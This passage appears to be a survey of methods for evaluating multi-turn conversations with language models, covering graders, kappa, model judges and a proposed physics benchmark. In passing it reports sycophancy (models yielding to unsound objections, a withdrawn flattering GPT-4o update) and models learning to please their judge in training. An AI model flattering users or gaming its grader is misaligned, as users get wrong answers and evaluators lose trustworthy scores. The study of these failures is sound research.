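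The same reply can also be right in one conversation and wrong in another. Luo and Gao give the example of a shop's assistant that promises delivery in three days. That promise is true for one business and made up for another, so the grader needs each business's own documents. Other faults become visible only when the grader reads several turns. An assistant may ask for information the customer has already given, contradict an earlier promise, or fail to notice that the customer keeps repeating a question because nobody has answered it.

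A later mistake may also result from an earlier one. Suppose a model wrongly says that the water level stays the same when the pebble sinks. Two turns later, the user asks what happens to a pond when someone drops an anchor from a boat, and the model reasons from its earlier answer that the level again stays the same. A grader who marks each turn separately counts two errors, although the model has misunderstood only one thing. The grader would learn more by recording the first error and checking whether the later reply follows from it.

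*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this. Its benchmark has 209 Chinese tasks with up to 76 turns each. In one task, the user revised a price several times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finally gave a price that the user had already replaced. The model's earlier replies had kept the old prices in the conversation, where they competed with the new ones.

A grader who sees too little of the conversation can make the opposite mistake and penalise a good correction. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine assistants that look things up for a user. Each conversation had an opening request and two follow-ups. A model judge marked each request separately and saw only the information the assistant had looked up for that request. The researchers warn that this judge can penalise an assistant for correcting an earlier wrong result or reusing something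 it found earlier. All nine assistants scored lower on the follow-ups than on the opening request. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 65.4% on the first follow-up, but it is unclear how much of this drop is due to the judge's limited view.

### Checking the result

The most objective method is to check only the result of the conversation, as τ-bench does by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. No one has to judge the conversation itself, but the method works only for tasks with a definite result, and it doesn't show why a model failed.

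In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had pairs of voice models talk to each other for a minute. In one task, the pair had to choose among five options, such as rehearsal rooms. Each model had private information ruling out two of them, so the models had to share what they had to find the remaining one. Pairs that included a model called MiniCPM-o succeeded in 17% of conversations on average, and those with PersonaPlex in 12%. The scores were similar, but the pairs failed in different ways. Those with MiniCPM-o reached a decision in only 41% of conversations, and 40% of those decisions were right. Those with PersonaPlex decided more often, but only 22% of their decisions were right.

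A model can also score well in a bad conversation. In another task, each model argued for a different option, and its score was how often the pair chose that option. A model could win by giving good reasons or by wearing its partner down, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't distinguish the two. A test of corrections has the same problem, because a model may reach the right answer by understanding the objection or just by giving in.

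### Checklists

A checklist lets the grader assess the conversation itself through a series of small judgements. Language models drafted most of RefineBench's criteria, but 262 physicians wrote those for HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. The tested model writes the next reply in a conversation, and GPT-4.1 judges which criteria the reply meets. The score is the reply's total points divided by the highest possible total. If a reply could earn 20 points, and it earns 15 but loses 8 for harmful advice, it scores 7/20, or 35%.

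HealthBench shows that experts can write in advance what a good open-ended reply should contain. But it grades only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't test whether the model would later withdraw harmful advice it had given.

Counting how many criteria a reply meets can also hide a serious error. In a task from Hy-MultiTurn, the user mentions early on that their couch is covered in cat hair and, dozens of turns later, asks for ten flowers that are easy to grow at home. A reply that recommends lilies, which are poisonous to cats, could still get the format and the other flowers right. Ye and colleagues therefore make some criteria essential and give a score of zero to any reply that fails one.

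They also report two scores: the weighted share of criteria met and the share of replies that meet all of them. GPT-5.5 scored highest on both, with 77.2% and 41.1%. The first score is better for comparing models and finding what they get wrong. The second is closer to what matters to a user who wants to send a document without checking it.

A checklist for a whole conversation has to allow for different paths. If a model gets the pebble question right at once, it has no mistake to correct, so marking the correction criterion as failed would lower the better model's score. Luo and Gao put unfinished conversations and those with no valid request into separate categories for this reason. They also separate failures of the model from cases where the business never supplied the necessary information. In a conversation about physics, a tester could separate a model's failure to use a correction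 from a simulated user's failure to state it clearly.

### Ratings from one to five

Some qualities are hard to turn into yes-or-no questions, so many studies use ratings, such as how coherent or natural a conversation is. The judge in ToolTurns rated five qualities on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Correctness makes up 30% of the total score, and consistency, relevance and efficiency 20% each. Adaptability, which includes handling clarifications and corrections, makes up only 10%.

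Each request also received a separate verdict on whether the assistant had fully met it. The two methods ranked the nine assistants very differently, with a correlation of only 0.23. The last column below shows the quality score recalculated without efficiency, with the other weights kept in proportion.

| Model | Requests completed | Quality score | Quality score without efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
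| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 0.809 | 0.860 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% | 0.685 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 0.759 | 0.816 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.5% | 0.740 | 0.781 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 0.817 | 0.847 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score of the nine assistants but completed the second-smallest share of requests. It looked things up least often, which helped its efficiency rating. Without that rating, Opus 4.8 would have had the highest score. The ratings may still be accurate, since an assistant can be brief, consistent and relevant without finding what the user needs. But the order of these two models depended on the weight given to each rating, and users who care mostly about corrections would choose different weights.

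### Preference votes

A grader can choose the better of two conversations instead of rating each one, which avoids having to decide what a 4 out of 5 means. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made this method popular in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. For MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-question tasks mentioned earlier, GPT-4 either gave marks out of ten or chose between two models' answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people's choices 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Ye and colleagues point out that MT-Bench no longer separates the best models, which score above nine out of ten.

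In Chatbot Arena, which later took the name LMArena, visitors type a message, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with games. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Visitors ask whatever they like, so the questions don't run out or become outdated as a fixed benchmark's do. Such leaderboards are still a common way to compare new models, but they have several known distortions.

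*Length and style.* People tend to prefer longer replies with headings and lists. The site's operators estimated the effect of these features in 2024 and found that length mattered most. They now adjust the main ranking to estimate which model would win if both replies had the same length and formatting. This can overcorrect when one reply is longer because it explains where the user's argument fails, since the extra length is then part of what makes it better.

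Companies can inflate a model's rating through selective submission, which means testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, though the leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. This is a small advantage in votes, but it can be enough to overtake a close rival. Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which came second, while the version it released to the public ranked far lower.

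*Agreement with the voter.* A voter who believes that the water level stays the same when the pebble sinks may prefer the model that agrees. The vote would reward sycophancy, which a test of corrections should detect. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Votes are useful evidence of what people like, but grading this conversation also requires knowing the physics.

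### How much do graders agree?

Percentages can make graders look more consistent than they are. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 conversations and agree on 84. If they had handed out their passes at random, both would have passed 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and both would have failed 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. They would have agreed on 82 conversations by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

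kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. In the example, both graders passed 82 conversations and they disagreed about 16. Each grader failed ten conversations, but only two of these were the same, so their grades would be of little help to a developer who wanted to know which conversations had gone wrong.

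If each grader had instead passed 50 conversations and they had again agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.68. Kappa therefore depends on how common passes are as well as how carefully the graders work. Small differences in kappa between studies therefore mean little, but large differences still suggest that some questions are much easier to grade than others.

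Graders agreed most on the clearest questions. For NC-Bench, which tests whether a reply is the right kind, Moore and colleagues compared their model judge with one person on 60 replies. Kappa was 0.90 for whether a reply passed and 0.75 for the exact type of reply. The second figure is lower partly because two graders can choose different labels that both count as a pass. The 0.90 is a rough estimate because the sample was small and included only three disagreements, and only one person graded it.

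In ToolTurns, kappa between people and the model judge was 0.68 for whether the assistant had met the request and 0.53 for the quality ratings. Agreement on quality was lower even though the kappa for quality was weighted to count a one-step disagreement much less than a disagreement of several steps.

People may agree even less about how good a conversation sounds. Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, studied the short interviews in which French medical students practise for their clinical exams. Six people without medical training rated 12 recorded and artificial interviews for naturalness, fluency and coherence, with two people rating each interview. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if both raters of each interview give it the same score, and about 0 if two ratings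 of one interview are no more alike than ratings of different ones. The correlation was 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence.

Twelve interviews are far too few for a precise figure. Agreement would also look poor if the interviews were about equally fluent, because the raters would have few real differences to agree on. Still, the study gives no reason to trust such ratings. The raters were also right in only 14 of 24 judgements about whether an interview was recorded or artificial.

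The same researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's checklist scores, which count the required steps each student completed, with those of human examiners on 67 recorded interviews. The intraclass correlation was 0.41 overall, but 0.85 when the student talked only to a patient and had no documents to analyse. Agreement was probably lower with documents because a transcript leaves out much of what happens when a student works from an X-ray or a test result. The comparison for naturalness was between people only, so it differs from this one in more than the type of question.

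| What the graders judged | Who was compared | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a reply passes (Moore and colleagues) | One person and a model | 0.90 (kappa) |
| Checklist, patient only, no documents (Bonzi and colleagues) | Human examiners and a model | 0.85 (intraclass correlation) |
| Type of reply (Moore and colleagues) | One person and a model | 0.75 (kappa) |
| Whether a request was met (Gholami and colleagues) | People and a model | 0.68 (kappa) |
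| Five quality ratings (Gholami and colleagues) | People and a model | 0.53 (weighted kappa) |
| Checklist, all interviews (Bonzi and colleagues) | Human examiners and a model | 0.41 (intraclass correlation) |
| Naturalness, fluency, coherence (Bonzi and colleagues) | Two people | −0.13 to 0.13 (intraclass correlation) |

Perfect agreement would be too much to ask, since oral examiners reached only 0.47 to 0.82 in the review by Torab-Miandoab and colleagues. Exam boards can improve on this by averaging several examiners. If the agreement between any two is r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k examiners as

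k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.47, averaging two examiners' scores gives a reliability of 0.64, and averaging five gives 0.82. An exam at the bottom of the reported range would need five examiners to be as reliable as an exam at the top with one. The formula assumes that the examiners err independently. If they all share a misconception about physics, or all prefer confident candidates, averaging won't remove the resulting errors.

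### When the judge is a model

A model can grade thousands of conversations at a far lower cost than people could, and on narrow questions it can match expert opinion. Kim and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 whether each voice model had behaved according to its assigned role, such as doctor or patient. Five human experts answered the same question in 140 cases. Opus 5 agreed with the majority of them in 89.3% of those cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 77% to 88%.

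This doesn't quite prove that Opus 5 was as good as an expert, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. Suppose five experts are each right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them would agree in about 75% of cases, but a sixth, equally accurate expert would match the majority in 83%. A fairer test would compare the model with each expert in turn, measuring both against the majority of the other experts. Even so, 89.3% is a strong result for a question of this type. It covers only role-keeping, and Kim and colleagues say that measuring how well and naturally a model converses remains an open problem at scale.

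High agreement among several model judges is weaker evidence. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro decide whether replies met their criteria. Pairs of judges agreed on 94.1% of verdicts on average, and a version of kappa for more than two graders was 0.835. This suggests the criteria were clear, but the three models may also share mistakes, since they learned from much of the same text. If all three believed the water level stays the same when the pebble sinks, they would all mark the right answer wrong.

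Their judges also differed in strictness. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about three to four points higher than the others, but the rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98 between judges. A lenient judge mostly raises every model's score, so testers can compare models scored by the same judge but shouldn't compare scores from different judges. The increase wasn't the same for every model, though, and the three judges' scores for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 8.7 points. Its average score was only 0.1 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 0.8 above Claude Opus 4.7's, so the order of these three means very little.

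*Do judges favour their own writing?* *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that models recognise and prefer their own text when judging quality. The paper's own experiment used tasks that a program can check, such as writing a text entirely in capitals. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and the researchers found a small edit that the program confirmed as a fix. They then asked that model and one from another family to accept or reject the edit.

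Models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference could be chance, and the other models' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44%. The experiment used only 85 drafts and four mid-range models, so a modest bias is still possible. Ye and colleagues also found no clear favouritism. On yes-or-no criteria, judges gave models of their own family only about 0.4 points extra, a difference that was not statistically significant.

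The medical interviews show a pattern consistent with a judge favouring its own writing on vaguer questions. GPT-4o-mini judged artificial interviews written by four models, including itself. Its own interviews received the highest average ratings for the relevance of the patient's replies, the doctor's adherence to the role, naturalness and coherence, and the second-highest for fluency, but they came last on the exam checklist. GPT-4o-mini may just write smoother dialogue, and Bonzi and colleagues did not test for favouritism. A tester could check for it by having judges from several model families grade the same conversations.

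The judge also rated the artificial interviews as more fluent than the recorded ones, whichever model had written them. Real speech contains hesitations and false starts, which don't make a doctor's questions any worse in an exam. A benchmark that used this rating could reward smooth wording more than interviewing skill.

The problem gets worse when developers train a model to score well with the judge. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. A model judge rewarded lines that matched the meaning and information of what the person had really said. The judge's scores rose throughout training. But when human graders chose between the model's line and the real one, without knowing which was which, they picked the model's line 36.5% of the time before this training and never after it.

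The model had learned to write long, overly agreeable and unnecessarily detailed replies. A version that Gandhi and colleagues trained directly on what people had said won 47.25% of its comparisons. The judge was also a small model, and a stronger one might be less likely to reward such long, agreeable replies. Still, the experiment shows why a rising score from a model judge needs checking against human judgments, especially if developers have used the same judge in training.

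### Checking the judge

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, even when one of them is human. Luo and Gao observed that reviewers who mark almost every conversation as a failure will agree very often. When the same reviewers start to recognise the successes, their agreement can fall even though their labels have improved. Luo and Gao therefore compare the labels from both people and model judges with those of separate, more experienced auditors.

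One way to score a judge is to take the share of faulty conversations it flags and subtract the share of sound ones it flags by mistake. If a judge flags 70% of the faulty conversations and 15% of the sound ones, it scores 0.55. A judge that flags everything or nothing scores zero. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the score also indicates how much of a real change it will detect. If a new version of the assistant reduces the share of faulty conversations by 10 percentage points, a judge that scores 0.55 will register a fall of only 5.5 points.

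Meta had used its model judges for over a year before anyone tested them in this way. On faults caused by the assistant's own limitations, the judges scored −0.022, no better than chance, even though separate checks on each judge had looked acceptable. After repeated audits and changes to the instructions and the judges, the score rose to 0.550, compared with 0.611 for human reviewers. On faults caused by missing business information, the judges scored 0.686 and the reviewers 0.553. Without a control group, it is uncertain which changes produced the improvement.

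People and models also made different mistakes, so it is useful to combine them. In Meta's procedure, a person and the model judge label each conversation independently. If they disagree, a more skilled reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision. When the question was whether one assistant had completed the customer's task, the model judge alone was right 75.6% of the time, people alone 67.9% and the combination 82.1%. For another assistant, the model judge and people were each right 75.0% of the time alone, and the combination 81.7%. Luo and Gao give no margins of error for these figures.

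A conversation benchmark could use the same procedure on a sample of its transcripts. The more skilled reviewers should also check some cases where the person and the judge agree, because both may have accepted the same fluent but wrong explanation.

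## What would a benchmark combining these parts look like?

A benchmark for introductory physics could begin with 1,000 questions that have definite answers. For example, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when a floating ice cube with a pebble inside it melts? Physics is a good subject to start with because graders can check the answers and common misconceptions are a source of plausible bad arguments.

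Each question starts a conversation. After the model has answered, explained its answer and responded to two follow-up questions, the tester copies the conversation and sends a different message in each copy, or branch. The branches share the same history, so a consistent difference between them must come from the message.

| Step | Fixed in advance | Who plays the user | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
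| Answer | Question and answer key | Script | Share of right answers |
| Explanation | Request to explain, and a checklist | Script | Share of explanations that meet every essential criterion |
| Predictions | Four variants of the question | Script, in new conversations | Predictors' gain over reading another model's explanation |
| Follow-up questions | Two cases the explanation should cover | Script, plus a simulated user for requests to clarify | Share right, split by whether the first answer was right |
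| Branches | One message for each branch | Script | How often the model changes its answer, and to what |
| New problems | Two problems that need the same idea | Script | Share of branches with both right, compared with the unchallenged branch |

### Before the branches

The model ends its first reply with "rises", "falls" or "stays the same", and a program compares that answer with the answer key. The instruction to end the reply this way appears in the same place in the prompt for every model, because moving such an instruction changed how often small models gave in to objections.

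In the next scripted turn, the model has to explain its answer. A model judge grades the explanation separately from the answer, because GPT-4 got its point on the CHSH question even though its justification was nonsensical. For this question, the explanation must include the point that the sunken pebble displaces only its own volume.

The tester can check the judge by having it grade explanations written to pass or to fail. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEQUOR* for a test of whether models keep following instructions over 50 turns. The judge they chose correctly identified 98.8% of the replies written to break an instruction, but only 88.3% of those written to follow one. A physics judge with the same error rates would reject more than one in ten good explanations.

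To test whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour, the tester gives the model four variants of the question, for example with a cork or an air bubble in the ice instead of a pebble. Each variant gets a new conversation, because a model that could see its explanation might try to stay consistent with it. Other models then predict the tested model's answers after reading either its explanation, another model's explanation of the same answer, or no explanation. The comparison with another model's explanation is necessary because most of the benefit that Mayne and colleagues measured remained when the explanation came from a different model.

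The follow-up questions are part of the original conversation and ask the model to apply the explanation to a new case, such as a glass of salt water. Asking it to restate the working would be too easy, since models that have just solved a problem can nearly always do that. The questions are fixed so that every model takes the same test. If the model asks what the user means, a simulated user answers from a list of facts that doesn't include the solution.

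A follow-up question may lead the model to notice that its first answer was wrong. The tester records this, and the scoring of the branches depends on the model's answer at the end of the shared part.

### The branches

Suppose the model still says that the level stays the same. The *sound* branch continues with "The water held up the whole pebble while it was in the ice, but now the glass holds up part of it, so your answer can't be right." This gives a good reason without stating that the level falls, so the model has to work that out instead of copying it.

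The *unsound* branch continues with "The pebble drops into the water when the ice melts and takes up room there, so your answer can't be right." The two objections are similar in length and tone, and neither gives a new answer. The *empty* branch asks "Are you sure?", and the *unchallenged* branch only asks the model to state its final answer again.

If the model was right, the tester leaves out the sound objection, because good reasons to abandon a right answer are rare. The unsound objection then measures how often the model drops a right answer. If the model was wrong, the unsound objection is a control for guessing. With three possible answers, a model that learns only that "stays the same" is wrong has a 50% chance of guessing "falls". If it switches to "falls" 80% of the time after the sound objection and 45% after the unsound one, the sound reason accounts for the 35-point difference.

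Every branch ends with two new problems that test whether the model can use the corrected idea elsewhere, which small models often failed to do with the logic puzzles of Choi and colleagues. In one problem, someone in a boat drops an anchor into a pond, and the water level falls. In the other, they throw a log overboard, and the level stays the same because the log floats. A model that has only learned to say "falls" will get the log problem wrong.

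The score is the model's success rate in the sound branch minus its rate in the unchallenged branch, since it might have solved these problems anyway. If it solves both problems in 65% of sound branches and 40% of unchallenged ones, the correction has added 25 points. In SEQUOR, models' average success at following a single instruction fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Both branches here are equally long, so comparing them removes most of the effect of a long conversation.

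### What existing benchmarks leave out

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests how a model responds to both valid and mistaken objections. Its 1,388 conversations cover 13 tasks. In 77 of them, the assistant's first answer is wrong and the user rightly questions it. In another 73, the first answer is right and the user wrongly disputes it. GPT-4 rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the conversation's score is its lowest rating.

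GPT-3.5 scored 9.18 at correcting wrong answers but 7.23 at defending right ones, while GPT-4 scored above 9.3 on both. An average of the two scores would have hidden GPT-3.5's weakness at defending right answers. The rating scale is harder to interpret. In one example, the user thought Dominic Thiem had won a tennis final. The model apologised and said the user was correct, then repeated that Novak Djokovic had won. It received 1 out of 10, although its final answer was right.

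In MT-Bench-101, the tested model must correct or defend an answer it didn't write. Bai and colleagues supply the earlier replies so that every model continues from the same coherent conversation. They found that this can also raise a model's scores, because the model picks up the style of the good replies it is shown. In a small comparison, ChatGLM3-6B's scores rose over the conversation when the earlier replies were supplied and fell when it wrote them itself.

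*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) also uses fixed conversations, 273 in all. Most test whether a model remembers instructions or personal details, or can return to an earlier draft. Only 50 test whether it stays consistent with the assistant's earlier statements. In one, the assistant explains that the user must register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi. The user later asks whether choosing a book is all that remains, and most of the models said yes.

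For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question about the last reply, such as whether any suggested dessert contains nuts. Model judges that answered these questions agreed with people 94% of the time, compared with 37% when they assessed the whole conversation against general criteria. This is a good reason to give the physics judge narrow questions too.

AskBench, which Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) introduced in *When and What to Ask*, puts the difficulty in the user's first message. This message lacks essential information in 400 of the 800 conversations and contains confident false claims in the other 400. For example, one user says that metformin, a diabetes drug, works by stimulating insulin secretion, and the model being tested has to correct this before answering. The language model that acts as judge also plays the user.

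| Step | MT-Bench-101 | MultiChallenge | AskBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own answer at stake | No | No | No, the user's claim is |
| Explanation scored separately | No | No | No |
| Predictions of answers to variants | No | No | No |
| Follow-up questions on an explanation | Only as separate tasks | No | No, the model asks the questions |
| Sound objection | Yes, to wrong answers | No | No |
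| Unsound objection | Yes, to right answers | Yes, in 50 conversations | Only as a claim made in advance |
| Empty and unchallenged branches | No | No | No |
| New problem after a correction | No | No | No |

Some older benchmarks come closer on single steps. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that MathChat-Bench includes follow-up questions, error correction and error analysis, and that MINT gives feedback on the tested model's own solutions. But MathChat-Bench has a separate task for each part. Linking the steps in one conversation lets a tester test, for example, whether a model defends its right answers better when it has explained them correctly.

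AskBench also shows that a rule about the order of turns can largely determine a score. In a strict version, the model's first reply may only ask for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered immediately in 387 of the 400 conversations with false claims. It corrected all the false claims in 73.5% of cases, but its accuracy was 1%, compared with 84% under the normal rules. In the physics test, a model that corrects itself during a follow-up question should therefore get credit, even though the correction came early.

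### Too few errors

A strong model makes few mistakes for the test to work with. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 questions yield 50 wrong answers. If the model corrects 30 of these after a sound objection, its measured rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136,

or 14 points either way. The true rate could easily be 50% or 70%. A second model that also made 50 errors and corrected 75% of them would not be clearly better, because the margin for the difference is about 18 points. Narrowing the margin on the 60% to five points would take 369 errors, and so nearly 7,400 questions at this accuracy.

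A benchmark of this kind will measure resistance to bad arguments much more precisely than use of good ones, unless the tester finds more of the model's errors. If the model drops 10% of its 950 right answers after an unsound objection, the margin of error is only about two percentage points.

*Harder questions* are the most natural remedy. A model that gets 60% right makes 400 errors, which reduces the margin to just under five points. But hard questions take longer to write and check, and the model may fail to use a correction because the subject is too difficult for it. They also don't stay hard for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam.

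Choosing questions that current models fail creates a further bias. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of six models failed it, and they acknowledge that this makes the benchmark unfair to those six. A tester could avoid this by using models that won't appear in the results to choose the questions.

Pooling errors from several subjects also narrows the margin. Twenty subjects with 50 errors each would give 1,000 errors and a margin of three points. But the result would be an average, which could hide that a model takes corrections well in law but badly in physics.

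Pooling repeated runs of the same question helps less than it seems to. If the tester runs the sound branch ten times for each of the 50 wrong answers, there are 500 results, but results for the same question tend to be alike. The standard correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 results are worth

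500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 91

independent ones, and the margin is still ten points. Even unlimited runs would be worth only 100.

The tester can create any number of *planted errors* by replacing the model's answers and explanations with wrong ones, and then run the branches as usual. Every model faces the same mistakes, and with 1,000 of them the margin of error falls to three points. However, planted errors are less realistic, since models repaired them more often than they repaired problems that real users had complained about.

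A compromise is to collect wrong answers from other models and present them as the tested model's own. These are real mistakes, though the tested model might not make them itself. The most useful benchmark would probably use a large set of these borrowed errors to compare models, and report results on each model's own errors separately as a check. If a model corrects 85% of the borrowed errors but 60% of its own, a combined score would mostly depend on how many of each the tester included.

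### Why each branch needs many runs

A model can react differently each time it receives the same message. Suppose one model always keeps the same 90 of 100 right answers after an unsound objection, while another has a 90% chance of keeping each answer on each run. Both score about 90% on a single run. Over ten runs, the first model keeps 90 answers every time, but the second keeps only about 35 every time, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. The first model's developer could look for a misunderstanding behind the ten answers it drops. Users of the second model couldn't rely on any particular answer.

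Google DeepMind measured this kind of consistency on easy questions in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

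The drop would probably be smaller on a random selection of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built their families from prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the gap may be a different size in a text conversation about physics. A tester can still use the method there by reporting, for each branch, both the average and the share of questions on which the model did the right thing in every run.

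Repeated runs also show whether an error is consistent or due to chance. A model with a 95% chance of solving each question on any try would correct about 95% of its errors just by starting again. The unchallenged branch measures some of this effect, but the model can see its earlier answer there and may repeat it. The tester should therefore also run the whole conversation several times from the beginning.

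More runs don't make up for a small set of questions. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 58.97, with a margin of 0.42 points. With 273 conversations, the choice of conversations alone would produce a margin of almost six points, so the published margin probably covers only the variation between runs. A comparison between two models is more precise than either score because both face the same hard questions, but a half-point margin still understates the uncertainty about how a model would do on a new set.

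### Scores and weights

The benchmark gives each model a profile of scores. The models, their scores and the two users' weights below are all invented. The prediction score is left out because it measures a gain rather than a share of successes.

| Invented score (%) | Model A | Model B | Weight for homework help | Weight for a research partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers right | 92 | 84 | 30% | 10% |
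| Explanations that pass | 78 | 80 | 15% | 15% |
| Follow-up questions right | 84 | 82 | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a sound objection | 55 | 85 | 10% | 30% |
| Right answers kept after an unsound objection | 94 | 70 | 25% | 10% |
| New problems solved after a correction | 50 | 72 | 5% | 20% |

With the homework weights, model A scores 83.4 and model B 79.1. With the research weights, A scores 69.4 and B 79.6. Equal weights would put B ahead by about three points. None of these choices is neutral, so a leaderboard with a single total should show the weights next to that total and let readers change them.

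The totals also differ in precision. Model A made 80 errors on 1,000 questions, so its 55% score for using sound objections has a margin of error of 11 points. That score has a weight of 0.3 in the research total, so it adds about three points of uncertainty there, but only one point to the homework total.

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen model, one mainly to ask for missing information and the other to correct false claims. On the AskBench conversations with false claims, the version trained to ask gave more right final answers (62.8% against 54.8%), but the version trained to correct dealt with every false claim far more often (89.4% against 64.1%). Which version is better depends on whether a user cares more about the final answer or about learning which of their beliefs were wrong.

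### Cost, secrecy and training on the test

Simulating the conversations would be fairly cheap. Testing a model with 95% accuracy takes three branches for each right answer and four for each wrong one, so ten runs of 1,000 questions come to 30,500 branches. At the ten cents per simulated conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, this would cost about $3,000 per model, though prices for current models may be higher or lower. The same number of conversations with people would cost $160,000 to $200,000, so people should repeat only a small part of the test.

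Writing the material would take longer. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues report that trained workers needed 154 minutes to write one test conversation from scratch and 74 minutes to edit one drafted by a model. At the faster rate, 1,000 items would take more than 1,200 hours. A physics item would probably take even longer, because someone also has to write variants, objections and new problems, and check that the objections meant to be sound are correct.

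Some items will turn out to be faulty. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that Scale Labs revised 54 of MultiChallenge's tasks, a fifth of the original number, about a year after release. Some had allowed several reasonable replies. Scale Labs also changed the judge, so old and new scores aren't directly comparable.

Publishing the questions would help outsiders find such faults, but developers could then train on them, deliberately or by accident. Bai and colleagues warn of this risk with their own data. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard for EnigmaEval, a set of long puzzles, carries contamination warnings for models tested after the puzzles were published. Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of their prompts, chosen to represent the whole set.

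A partly public test can also show whether a model was trained on the public questions. Suppose 200 questions are public, 800 equally hard ones are secret, and a model gets 90% of the public ones right but 75% of the secret ones. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about five points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester could publish each year's secret questions after use and write new ones, which would take another thousand hours of work.

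Even secret questions reach the developer when the tester sends them to a model running on the developer's computers. DeepMind began a pilot in August 2026 that may help. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes using cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. In principle, such an environment could run the test without showing the questions to the developer or the model's weights to the tester.

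A developer can also train a model on the format without seeing any of the questions. If every unsound objection mentioned a textbook and no sound one did, the model could learn to reject objections that mention textbooks. Rewriting the questions alone wouldn't prevent this, so the writers need to vary the wording within each branch and use the same phrases in sound and unsound arguments.

Training a model to meet a checklist can worsen behaviour that the checklist doesn't measure. In the AskBench work, Zhao and colleagues trained one version of a model to correct false claims. The share of conversations in which it dealt with all of them rose from 18.8% to 89.4%, but the share in which it asked a needless question after everything was settled rose from 0.8% to 46.3%.

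The training and the evaluation also used the same model judge. Under that judge, the trained model's score on MedQA, a set of ordinary medical exam questions, rose from 65.3% to 99.2%, above the 94.3% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Practice at correcting users doesn't seem enough to explain such a large gain. The model may have learned to satisfy the judge, or some of the training questions may have overlapped with the test. For the physics benchmark, it would be sensible to use a judge that no developer has used in training, and to count needless questions and needless corrections.

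## Can the ability be measured at all?

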